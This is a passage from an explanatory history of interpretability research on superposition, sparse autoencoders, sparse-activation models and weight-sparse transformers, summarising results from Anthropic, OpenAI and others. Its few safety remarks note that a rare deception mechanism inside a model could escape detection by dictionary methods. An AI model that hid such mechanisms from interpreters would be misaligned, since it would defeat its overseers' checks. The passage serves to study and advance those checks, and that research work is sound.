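They explained why with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even though the model has no superposition.

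The team concluded that changing a language model's design could not give every neuron a single meaning. The experiment undermined much of Elhage and colleagues' hope of learning from even a weak model without superposition. It also showed that a neuron can have several meanings for a reason other than superposition.

The remaining approach was dictionary learning. Standard algorithms for it are more powerful than a sparse autoencoder, but Bricken and colleagues thought this might be a drawback, because the algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot extract from its activations, whereas an autoencoder's encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers. In notes from May 2023, Anthropic already leaned towards autoencoders for this reason, but reported that they were more fragile and more sensitive to their settings.

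The July notes show how unsettled the theory was. Anthropic had worried about a toy network that did not seem to fit the idea of features as overlapping directions, and now found that the network had simply trained badly. In May, the team had also described small models in which attention heads, which move information between tokens, seemed to share their tasks in superposition. It then worked out how a simpler two-head model did this. One head always made a prediction, and the other cancelled it unless a particular token had appeared earlier. The team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for this.

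*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a project supervised by Sharkey, reported the first substantial results on existing language models. The team trained autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. To rate a feature, they had GPT-4 describe it from samples of text that activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

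In the early layers of the smaller model, the autoencoder's features scored much higher than single coordinates, random directions or those found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. The scores themselves were modest. The first five features in one dictionary, which the team listed without selecting them, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

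The team also tested whether the features affected the model's behaviour. They gave it sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They replaced the values of selected features with those from a version that named Vanessa instead of Bob. To shift the model's prediction, they had to change fewer features than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

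But the dictionaries left out a good deal. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so this is a large loss of accuracy. They also could not reliably train dictionaries with more features than neurons on MLP layers, where Anthropic's researchers had been stuck since 2021.

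### 512 neurons and 4,096 features

Bricken and colleagues worked directly on an MLP layer. They chose a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained it on 100 billion tokens, then trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from its MLP layer, whereas Cunningham's team had used at most 50 million vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and Bricken's team examined one with 4,096 most closely.

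Of these 4,096 features, 168 never activated across 100 million tokens, and another 292 activated on fewer than one token in a million and were unusual in other ways. The team excluded both groups from its analysis, so its findings concern the remaining 3,636.

The team first studied a few features that were easy to check. It said it had picked them because simple rules could identify the text they responded to. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron did anything similar, and the one whose activity was closest responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part of it. Other features responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

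"Towards Monosemanticity" used a blinded rating to assess the typical feature. Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored 412 samples from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The maximum score, 14, required a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the text that activated a feature and the tokens the feature made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not suggest what the neuron represented.

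The samples covered the whole range of a feature's activity, which avoids one weakness of the older method, criticised by Bolukbasi and colleagues, of looking only at the sentences that activated a neuron most. The difference in scores is too large to dismiss easily, even though it comes from a single rater on the team. Jermyn may also sometimes have been able to guess which were features and which were neurons, because features are active on far fewer tokens than neurons are.

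Features also scored higher than neurons in the automated ratings, but one control experiment makes those ratings harder to interpret. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote a description of each feature and neuron and used it to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were better for features. It also used the descriptions to judge which tokens each feature or neuron made more likely, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

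The team then shuffled the weights of the language model, so that it no longer computed anything useful, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The median feature of this scrambled model scored higher on the automated measure of activity than the median feature of the real one. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", which made them very easy to describe. A dictionary can therefore contain interpretable features that come from the text and reveal nothing about what the model has learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later found that common measures of an autoencoder's quality were broadly similar for random and trained models, across model sizes and layers.

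Other tests did separate the real model from the scrambled one. When Claude judged which tokens a feature made more likely, its results for the scrambled model were no better than chance. Human ratings also favoured the real model.

The causal tests are the best reason to think that the features belong to the model. The autoencoder receives only the MLP layer's activations, with no information about how the model uses them. If a feature that responds to Arabic also makes Arabic output more likely, the autoencoder's training cannot have created that connection. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero while the model read Arabic text, it predicted the text less well. They also fixed features at high values while the model was writing, and it produced the kind of text those features appeared to represent.

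A second model, identical except for its random starting weights, had many of the same features. The median feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The two models' Arabic features had a correlation of 0.91 in their activity but only 0.23 in their effects on all output tokens. The effects agreed on Arabic tokens and looked like random noise on most of the others. The team took this noise as a sign of interference, which one would expect if the features were in superposition.

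They were least confident about how much of the layer the dictionary explained. They compared the model's normal loss L with its loss Lₛ when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the MLP activations, and its loss L₀ when they set those activations to zero. The share of the layer's effect that the dictionary recovered is

(L₀ − Lₛ) / (L₀ − L).

This was 79% for the main dictionary and 94.5% for the largest, which had 131,072 features. Bricken and colleagues called the measure an overestimate, because a model with its only MLP layer switched off is a very poor baseline. They mentioned informal experiments in which a new model with a small MLP layer reached similarly high percentages.

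The 79% figure measures what the features preserve, whether or not anyone can explain them. Greenblatt's standard was about explanations, and testing those would mean replacing each feature's activity with the activity its description predicts. Bricken and colleagues estimated that doing this for 100,000 features would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens, and they did not attempt it.

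### Feature splitting

In the dictionary with 512 features, one feature responded to base64 text. Three did in the dictionary with 4,096, and many more did in larger ones. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. This distinction is useful to the model because the tokenizer usually merges neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The third feature puzzled the team until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for such a feature, so it supports the advocates' argument that a list of features could reveal things researchers had not known to test for.

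Feature splitting makes it harder to say what a complete list of features would be. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the model has a fixed set of true features, many of them close together, and that a small dictionary merges neighbours into one. On this view, a small dictionary is a useful summary, and choosing exactly the right size matters less than it had seemed. But they also considered that some features might form continuous families, such as curves at different angles, which a dictionary can divide ever more finely. In that case, there might be no "correct number of features".

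The penalty can also create features. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, including one for "the" in mathematics. Suppose the model represents "the" and "mathematics" as two perpendicular directions, each with the value 1. If the dictionary has a separate entry for each, their total activity is 2. A single entry for "the in mathematics", halfway between them, gives an equally good reconstruction with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty, so the autoencoder may learn a combined feature even when the model represents the two separately.

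Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their penalty might favor combined features too strongly, but thought that some of these features were real. If the model represented "the" and mathematics separately, it could only add its predictions for tokens that usually follow "the" to its predictions for tokens common in mathematics. A combined feature lets it give "denominator" a higher probability. The paper does not establish how many of its features are of this kind.

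The team had hoped to settle the number of features with a measure of total information, but on the language model this measure generally did not match their judgement of which features were interpretable. Cunningham's team also varied the penalty and saw a smooth trade-off between activity and error, with no sudden bend to suggest one correct decomposition. They took this as some evidence that there isn't one. The advocates' preliminary answer to Segerie's objection about the missing definition of a feature had failed its first test on a real model.

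Related features in the language model also clustered closely together, probably because they made similar tokens more likely. The team had expected features to spread out, as they had in the toy models, where this reduced interference between them. Bricken and colleagues said that their earlier picture had been "missing something crucial", although they were now more confident that some version of the superposition hypothesis was true.

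### "Engineering rather than science"

Anthropic made the claim about engineering in its public announcement of the paper, describing it as something the company felt "for the first time". The claim concerned only the next obstacle. The paper's prediction was more careful: "a large chunk" of the work would depend on a difficult problem of engineering and scale, a kind of problem the leading AI companies had a lot of experience with.

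There was a good argument that the rest was engineering. The method had worked on one model, more data had made the features clearer, and nobody had found a reason it would fail on larger models. The difficulty was size. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide, the encoder and decoder would each need 10,000 × 1,000,000 weights, or 20 billion in total. Many features would be rare, so the autoencoder might have to process much of the model's training text. Bricken and colleagues thought this could take more compute than training the model itself, as Conjecture's team had warned. Cunningham's team had used far less compute on their autoencoders than had gone into training their models, but their dictionaries were small and lost a lot of information.

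Yet several of the open problems listed in the same paper were scientific, and spending more on computing would not necessarily solve them. The team had no reliable way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one and described itself as "wandering in the dark". It did not know how the number of features, or the amount of data needed to find them, would grow with the size of the model. It also wrote that even if sparse autoencoders fully solved superposition, at least one more fundamental barrier would remain, that of turning an understanding of millions of small parts into an understanding of the whole.

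Using a one-layer model also limited what the experiment could show. Its only MLP layer acts almost directly on the output, so researchers can check what a feature means by looking at the tokens it makes more likely. This check is much weaker for a feature in the middle of a deep model, which acts through many later layers. Bricken and colleagues noted that the simple path to the output also made features more likely to be directions, so their results might not carry over to deeper models. They took some reassurance from Cunningham's work on such models, although dictionary learning's advantage over other methods had faded in the later layers.

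A few days after Anthropic's paper, a member of Cunningham's team posted *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, which traced both projects to Conjecture's interim report and treated their agreement as a form of replication. The agreement is more impressive because the two teams had examined different parts of different models.

Nanda, by then working outside Anthropic, repeated the main experiment on another one-layer model and reported that the core findings held up, in a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. Of the first eight ordinary features Nanda looked at, six seemed interpretable. About 92% of the features were spread over many neurons and only 4% corresponded closely to a single neuron, so someone inspecting neurons individually would have missed nearly all of them.

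Nanda also found that more than half of the dictionary's features were almost never active, and that the encoder used nearly the same direction for all of them. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. A second autoencoder, trained from a different random start, had the same direction, which suggested that it reflected something in the model, but Nanda could not work out what it meant. When Nanda prevented the autoencoder from using that direction, a similar group formed around a new one. Anthropic's researchers had seen such features too and thought they were a by-product of training. They later wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of papers and notes on interpretability, that these features took up most of the dictionary in very wide autoencoders and were a barrier to building larger autoencoders. This was an engineering problem of the kind Anthropic had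 predicted, but it was also a sign of how little anyone understood about what the method was finding.

Sharkey, who had helped to start this line of work, expected sparse autoencoders to remain central to the field but listed faults that more computing power would not fix. They find directions that are easy to separate in the activations, which may not be the units the model uses, and Sharkey thought the features were probably too fine-grained. They also do not summarise how features interact, which leaves a gap between a list of features and an account of circuits. Casper had seen that gap as the main difficulty, and "Towards Monosemanticity" did little to close it. The closest the paper comes to describing a mechanism is a set of loops in which one feature makes certain tokens more likely and those tokens activate another feature at the next step. One pair of features alternates between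 words in capitals and underscores to write variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. The paper notes that these loops are not circuits in the usual sense, because the features are connected through the text and not through the model's weights.

For safety, rare features are the most serious problem. Under the loss given above, adding a feature to the dictionary that is active on a fraction p of inputs, with value v and nothing else active, lowers the average loss by p(v − λ/2)². Learning a rare feature therefore lowers the loss very little, however important the feature may be to the model's behaviour. A feature active on one token in a hundred million, Olah's guess for his own name, would occur about 80 times in Anthropic's 8 billion activation vectors. An equally strong feature active on one token in a thousand would lower the loss 100,000 times as much. A mechanism for deception active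 only in unusual situations might be rarer still. Even in the one-layer model, the largest dictionaries, with up to 131,072 features for 512 neurons, kept turning up new and rarer features, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that they had not found them all.

Olah returned to the question in Anthropic's notes for July 2024, after several teams had applied the method to much larger models. Superposition had been his main concern a year earlier, and he now wrote that researchers had made "very significant progress" on it. He listed five further hurdles, and then the challenge of understanding a network once those were overcome. He was optimistic because researchers could work on several of the hurdles at once, whereas superposition had often held up everything that came after it. But he also compared very rare features, which might make up the vast majority of a model's features, to dark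 matter. Finding them might be "effectively impossible" without a far more efficient method, and he did not know whether one existed.

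## Did superposition cause the earlier failures?

Advocates thought language models had been hard to analyze because the models store more features than they have neurons, so they expected dictionary learning to work. If they were right, a network with less superposition should be easier to understand. It should also perform worse for its size, because it would have to drop features that superposition would let it keep. Critics such as Casper expected much less from dictionary learning, because neurons might have several meanings for other reasons and researchers who knew every feature would still have to work out what the network did with them.

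If a method makes a network readable by pushing each feature onto its own neuron, that does not prove the network had superposition, because it may only have stored two features diagonally across two neurons. The effect on performance helps to distinguish the two cases. Realigning two features with two neurons should barely affect performance, whereas removing superposition forces the network to either lose features or grow.

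### Softmax linear units

In June 2022, three months before the toy-models paper, much the same Anthropic team tried to build language models with less superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function of the MLP layers to

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

The fractions add up to 1 across the layer, and the neurons with the largest inputs get most of the total, so strong neurons suppress weak ones. A feature carried by one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training therefore favors giving features their own neurons.

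The neurons became much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales a layer's activations to give them an average of zero and a standard spread. This step can undo the suppression. The new function turns a feature spread over two of four neurons, (1, 1, 0, 0), into about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). The LayerNorm then turns this into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would give for the original vector. The team inspected activations before the LayerNorm, where such a feature looks negligible.

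To see whether this happened in practice, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The researcher knew which examples were which, but thought the effect was too striking to be due to bias.

Elhage and colleagues called the recovery of performance the first real, "albeit circumstantial", evidence for superposition over other explanations. The drops in performance follow the pattern the hypothesis predicts. However, the team had originally added the LayerNorm to fix the scale of the activations and make training easier. Some of the recovery may have come from those effects, so its size does not measure how much the models depended on superposition.

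To measure interpretability, some of the researchers looked at 60 random neurons from each of ten models, five with the new function and five without. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons were interpretable without the new function and about 60% with it. In the largest, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

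Casper objected that this evaluation relied on intuition. The experiment measured how readily people could think of an explanation, and nobody had used the explanations to do anything. The researchers later became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron's strongest activations may have one meaning while its weaker ones have many. The new function makes this problem especially serious because it encourages exactly that arrangement.

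Still, the team could now understand neurons it had been unable to understand before, especially in the early layers. One responded to numbers only when they counted people. Three others responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Elhage and colleagues also warned that even if every neuron were easy to interpret, people would still be far from understanding a large model as a whole, which was much of what Casper would argue a year later.

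### Neurons in ordinary language models

In 2023 two groups surveyed the neurons of unaltered models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the work that Anthropic's researchers had done by eye. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, and a score measured how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations on other text, as in Cunningham's later work on features. Fewer than 2% of GPT-2's neurons had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activity.

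A low score can mean that the neuron has several meanings, that it has one meaning GPT-4 missed, or that a sentence is too short to describe it. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did and that asking it to revise them raised the scores. Training models with different activation functions also raised the scores, which suggests that part of the difficulty came from the neurons. The method worked less well on larger models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*.

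Even the high scores were not very reliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron responded to all text about the proposed concept and to nothing else, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model used the concept. The explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little effect on how the model used the concepts.

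Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, came closer to identifying the cause. They chose more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French or a word is a past-tense verb, and looked for the neurons that represented them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to k neurons. If a probe works with k = 1, that neuron may be dedicated to the feature, but if it needs several, the model probably spreads the feature among them.

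In the early layers, many neurons each responded to a large collection of unrelated phrases, and the probes could recover a particular phrase only by combining a few neurons. In the middle layers, some features, such as French text and Python code, seemed to have their own neurons. The sizes of the weights also suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers used much more superposition than the rest. These results matched the toy models' prediction that common features would have their own neurons and rare ones would share.

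These results agree with Anthropic's experience. Its researchers had made almost no progress on the early layers of ordinary models, where Gurnee and colleagues found the most superposition. They had also struggled with the deeper layers, but sparse probes may understate the difficulty there because a probe finds only the neurons that match a feature someone has already thought of.

Sparse probes also cannot show that a neuron has only one meaning. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words would do equally well with a neuron for politicians or a neuron for people in general. Needing several neurons to detect a feature also doesn't prove that there are more features than dimensions, because the same thing would happen if features simply didn't line up with individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues considered superposition perhaps the most significant obstacle to understanding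 neurons in language models, but they took the link between superposition and polysemantic neurons from earlier work and did not test it against alternatives.

### Other reasons for several meanings

Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who wanted people to stop using "polysemanticity" and "superposition" as synonyms, described three ways a neuron could have several meanings without superposition. One is the diagonal arrangement, which a network may have good reason to learn. To multiply two numbers, for example, it can use the identity

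xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

ReLU neurons can approximate the squares of x + y and x − y, so every neuron responds to one of these two combinations. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find that every neuron responds to both, even though two dimensions are enough to represent two numbers.

Another possibility is that networks store some information in a form other than directions. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. A circle takes up two dimensions, with day d at roughly

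(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

When a model works out which day comes two days after Monday, moving its activations around the circle changes the answer. Someone who assumes that every feature is a single direction could mistake the circle for seven features in superposition, arranged like the pentagon in the toy model but with seven corners. Seven separate features would describe the calculation poorly, because it depends on the order of the days.

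Chan's remaining possibility is that a network memorises data in a dense code, much as a computer file stores it, with no meaningful features. Theorists use such codes to prove how much a network can store, but Chan thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce them.

Lecomte and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a neuron can also acquire several meanings by chance. A network starts with random weights, so two unrelated features may both have their strongest connection to the same neuron, and training can then reinforce the overlap. If 100 features each start out attached to one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs will share a neuron (100 × 99/2 pairs, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000), even though there are 900 more neurons than features. A second meaning can also improve a model's predictions, as it did in Anthropic's one-neuron model.

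Chan still thought superposition probably caused a substantial part of what researchers had observed, and had no clear demonstration of an alternative in a real model. The alternatives matter because they call for different remedies. Researchers can undo a diagonal arrangement by rotating the axes and can avoid chance collisions by training differently, and neither remedy should make the model lose features.

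### Models with most of their connections removed

OpenAI ran the most direct test of the diagnosis in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the models' weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced how many they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Such sparsity leaves each neuron with only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

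The team then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it by freezing as many parts of the model as possible at their average values. At the same accuracy, circuits in a sparse model were about one sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Freezing only the parts in the circuit severely damaged performance, so those parts were necessary for the task.

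The circuit for closing strings had only 12 parts and nine connections, so it could be drawn in full. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model writes.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and the model writes two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this account that a long nested list would dilute the average and make the model write one bracket when it needed two. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability, which the team had not analysed. Casper had asked for explanations that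 would predict something new about a network's behaviour, and this one did.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly clear. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. They suggested that a little superposition may always be worthwhile, or that their models were still too narrow. The second explanation would fit the finding that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability.

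*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on children's stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, but only some of them did on the third. Drori also used the method to look for a circuit that could not have a sensible purpose, one that writes "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Drori found one with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding circuit for "he" and "she" needed about ten parts.

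A further test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", in which the pronoun must match the first name. In all the sentences Drori used to find the circuit, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by pairing the second name with the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must have been using another method. Casper had warned of this danger, that researchers may cut a working circuit out of a network that does not use it. Drori concluded that the search method was at fault and that the results had little bearing on sparse training itself. Drori had also frozen unwanted parts at zero instead of at their averages, which gave smaller circuits and may have made them less faithful.

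Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights, which avoided the problem of choosing a circuit. They set a weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. Then, on new text, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned. The table shows the share of nonzero weights for which a rule passed this test reliably.

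| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code by Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, where sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable rule by a factor of about six. Most weights still had none. More of them may have a simple role than this suggests, because the rules could refer only to nearby words, not to meanings. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate weights had rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

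Sparse connections do not automatically make neurons easier to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, removed weights from trained image models and found that the neurons were no more interpretable than before. A model that has learned to share neurons among features presumably still does so after pruning, so the sparsity constraint may have to be present during training.

### Compressing features that researchers already know

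In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited how many neurons could be active instead of how many connections they had. Their five-layer model, trained on simple stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but uses only the eight most active for each token. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons and used the descriptions to tell text that activated them from text that did not. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to predict text as well as the dense one.

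The sparse model's neurons mostly had clear meanings, so the team could see how those meanings combined when there were fewer neurons. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones, while each sparse neuron contributed to only about 20 dense ones. One dense neuron combined body parts, expressions of time and two other unrelated patterns. The toy models had produced such mixtures from features researchers invented, but these features came from a model trained on language.

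This is good evidence that compression produces polysemantic neurons, but weaker evidence that ordinary models acquire them in the same way, because the dense layer learned by copying a sparse one rather than by predicting text. Another comparison suggests a further cause. A dense model with the full 8,192 neurons per layer scored 67%, only slightly better than the smaller dense model and far below the sparse one of the same width. If neurons had several meanings only because there were too few of them, this model should have done much better. Perhaps it had even more features to store, but ordinary training may also do little to keep features apart even when the network has room, as the work on chance collisions would suggest.

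Some of the earlier difficulty may also have come from researchers' methods. Earlier comparisons had often used the outputs of the MLP layers to represent "neurons", although these outputs belong to the residual stream and have no preferred axes. The 2021 study of BERT had a similar weakness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neurons' own activations to look for subject-verb agreement circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model. These circuits were about 100 times smaller than those found with MLP outputs. With a better estimate of each neuron's influence as well, about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the model's behaviour on the task, and the circuits were as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

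The test covers only one task, so the neurons in a small circuit can still have many other meanings. In the toy models, too, superposition caused little trouble on a narrow range of inputs. A commenter on Drori's post suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons had the same fault as the pruned circuits. Even so, the result weakens the claim that researchers couldn't make progress on ordinary neurons until they had undone superposition.

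The experiments suggest that superposition was probably a large cause of the difficulty in interpreting neurons, but not the only one. The tests that reduced superposition most also changed other things. Sparse training removes diagonal arrangements and chance collisions along with superposition, so its success cannot be credited to removing any one of them.

### The cost of readable models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. This figure overstates how much superposition helps a network, because some of the extra computation is due to hardware designed for dense calculations and a training method that leaves many neurons unused. But the team did not expect sparse models ever to become as efficient as dense ones, and in a summary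 of the paper Gao thought it unlikely that anyone would train a leading model this way.

They proposed two ways around this problem. One was to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that larger models reuse the same kinds of circuits. The other was to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with simple maps between their activations, and use the sparse model to explain how the dense one handles a single important subject, such as deception. In a first attempt, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark.

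Other researchers have looked for more efficient designs. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, the approach that gave Elhage and colleagues some hope in 2022. Korznikov and colleagues found that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. However, their model was tiny, and its neurons dealt mostly with simple patterns in children's stories. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), researchers still find it hard to keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

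When Leo Gao posted the work on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Even in the small models, the bracket circuit had about 1,500 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could have traced it without already knowing the task. Casper made a similar complaint, that researchers succeed where they can guess the algorithm in advance. Gao and colleagues expected explanations of complex behaviour to be so large that people would need AI systems to understand them. They also acknowledged that capable models might do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", however cleanly their features were separated.

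## Does dictionary learning recover the features of large models?

If the only problems left after October 2023 were engineering ones, larger dictionaries trained on more data should have come steadily closer to a complete list of a model's features. Anthropic and OpenAI both built such dictionaries within eight months. As the dictionaries grew, they came closer by some measures but got worse by others, which is harder to reconcile with that prediction.

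### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. All three were trained on activations from a single point in the network, the residual stream halfway through. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, compared with 131,072 in the largest dictionary for the one-layer model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

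Many of the features were far more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and in pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. When the team held this feature at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another feature responded to mistakes in code, such as a misspelled variable or a division by zero, but not to typing errors in English prose. When the team raised it while Claude read correct code, the model reported an error that did not exist. A third responded to functions that add numbers, including one that did no adding itself but called another that did.

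The team also checked that the autoencoder had not simply rediscovered neurons. In the smallest dictionary, 82% of the features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. The method therefore worked on a large model, which many people had doubted in 2023.

The larger dictionaries also wasted much of their capacity on dead features, defined as those that never activated across 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so only about 12 million of its 34 million features were active.

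A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, showed that much of this waste was avoidable. They dropped the penalty on activity and instead kept only the k most active features on each token, setting the rest to zero. This stopped the autoencoder from underestimating how active each feature was, a known side effect of the penalty. They also started training with the encoder and decoder pointing in the same directions, and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the others had missed. Up to 90% of the features died in some experiments without these two measures, but only 7% died with them in a dictionary of 16 million features trained on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4.

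Reconstruction error fell smoothly as the dictionaries grew, so researchers could predict the error of a larger one. Anthropic had expected engineering to produce this kind of progress. But larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The number of tokens needed for training grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of features. A dictionary ten times larger therefore trained on only about 4.5 times as much text, which left each feature with less than half as much data to learn from. Gao and colleagues pointed out that this trend must break down eventually.

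### The features that were missing

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. They then took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared how often each word appeared in the training text with whether it had a feature.

A dictionary with N working features had an even chance of including a concept that appeared about once in N tokens, or slightly less often. With 12 million working features, the threshold was slightly rarer than one token in 12 million. By this rule, a dictionary would need roughly 100 million working features to have an even chance of including Olah's name, if his guess about its frequency was right, and about a billion for a concept that appeared once in a billion tokens.

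A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. The team's example was New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. This is a problem for enumerative safety, because someone reading through the list of features would not find the city there.

Templeton and colleagues thought their set of features was probably incomplete by orders of magnitude, even for the one layer they had studied. Finding all the features in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude, which they said "won't be tenable" without more efficient methods. In *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, OpenAI suggested that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. It also reported that many of the features it had already found showed no clear pattern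 in when they activated.

### What the reconstruction lost

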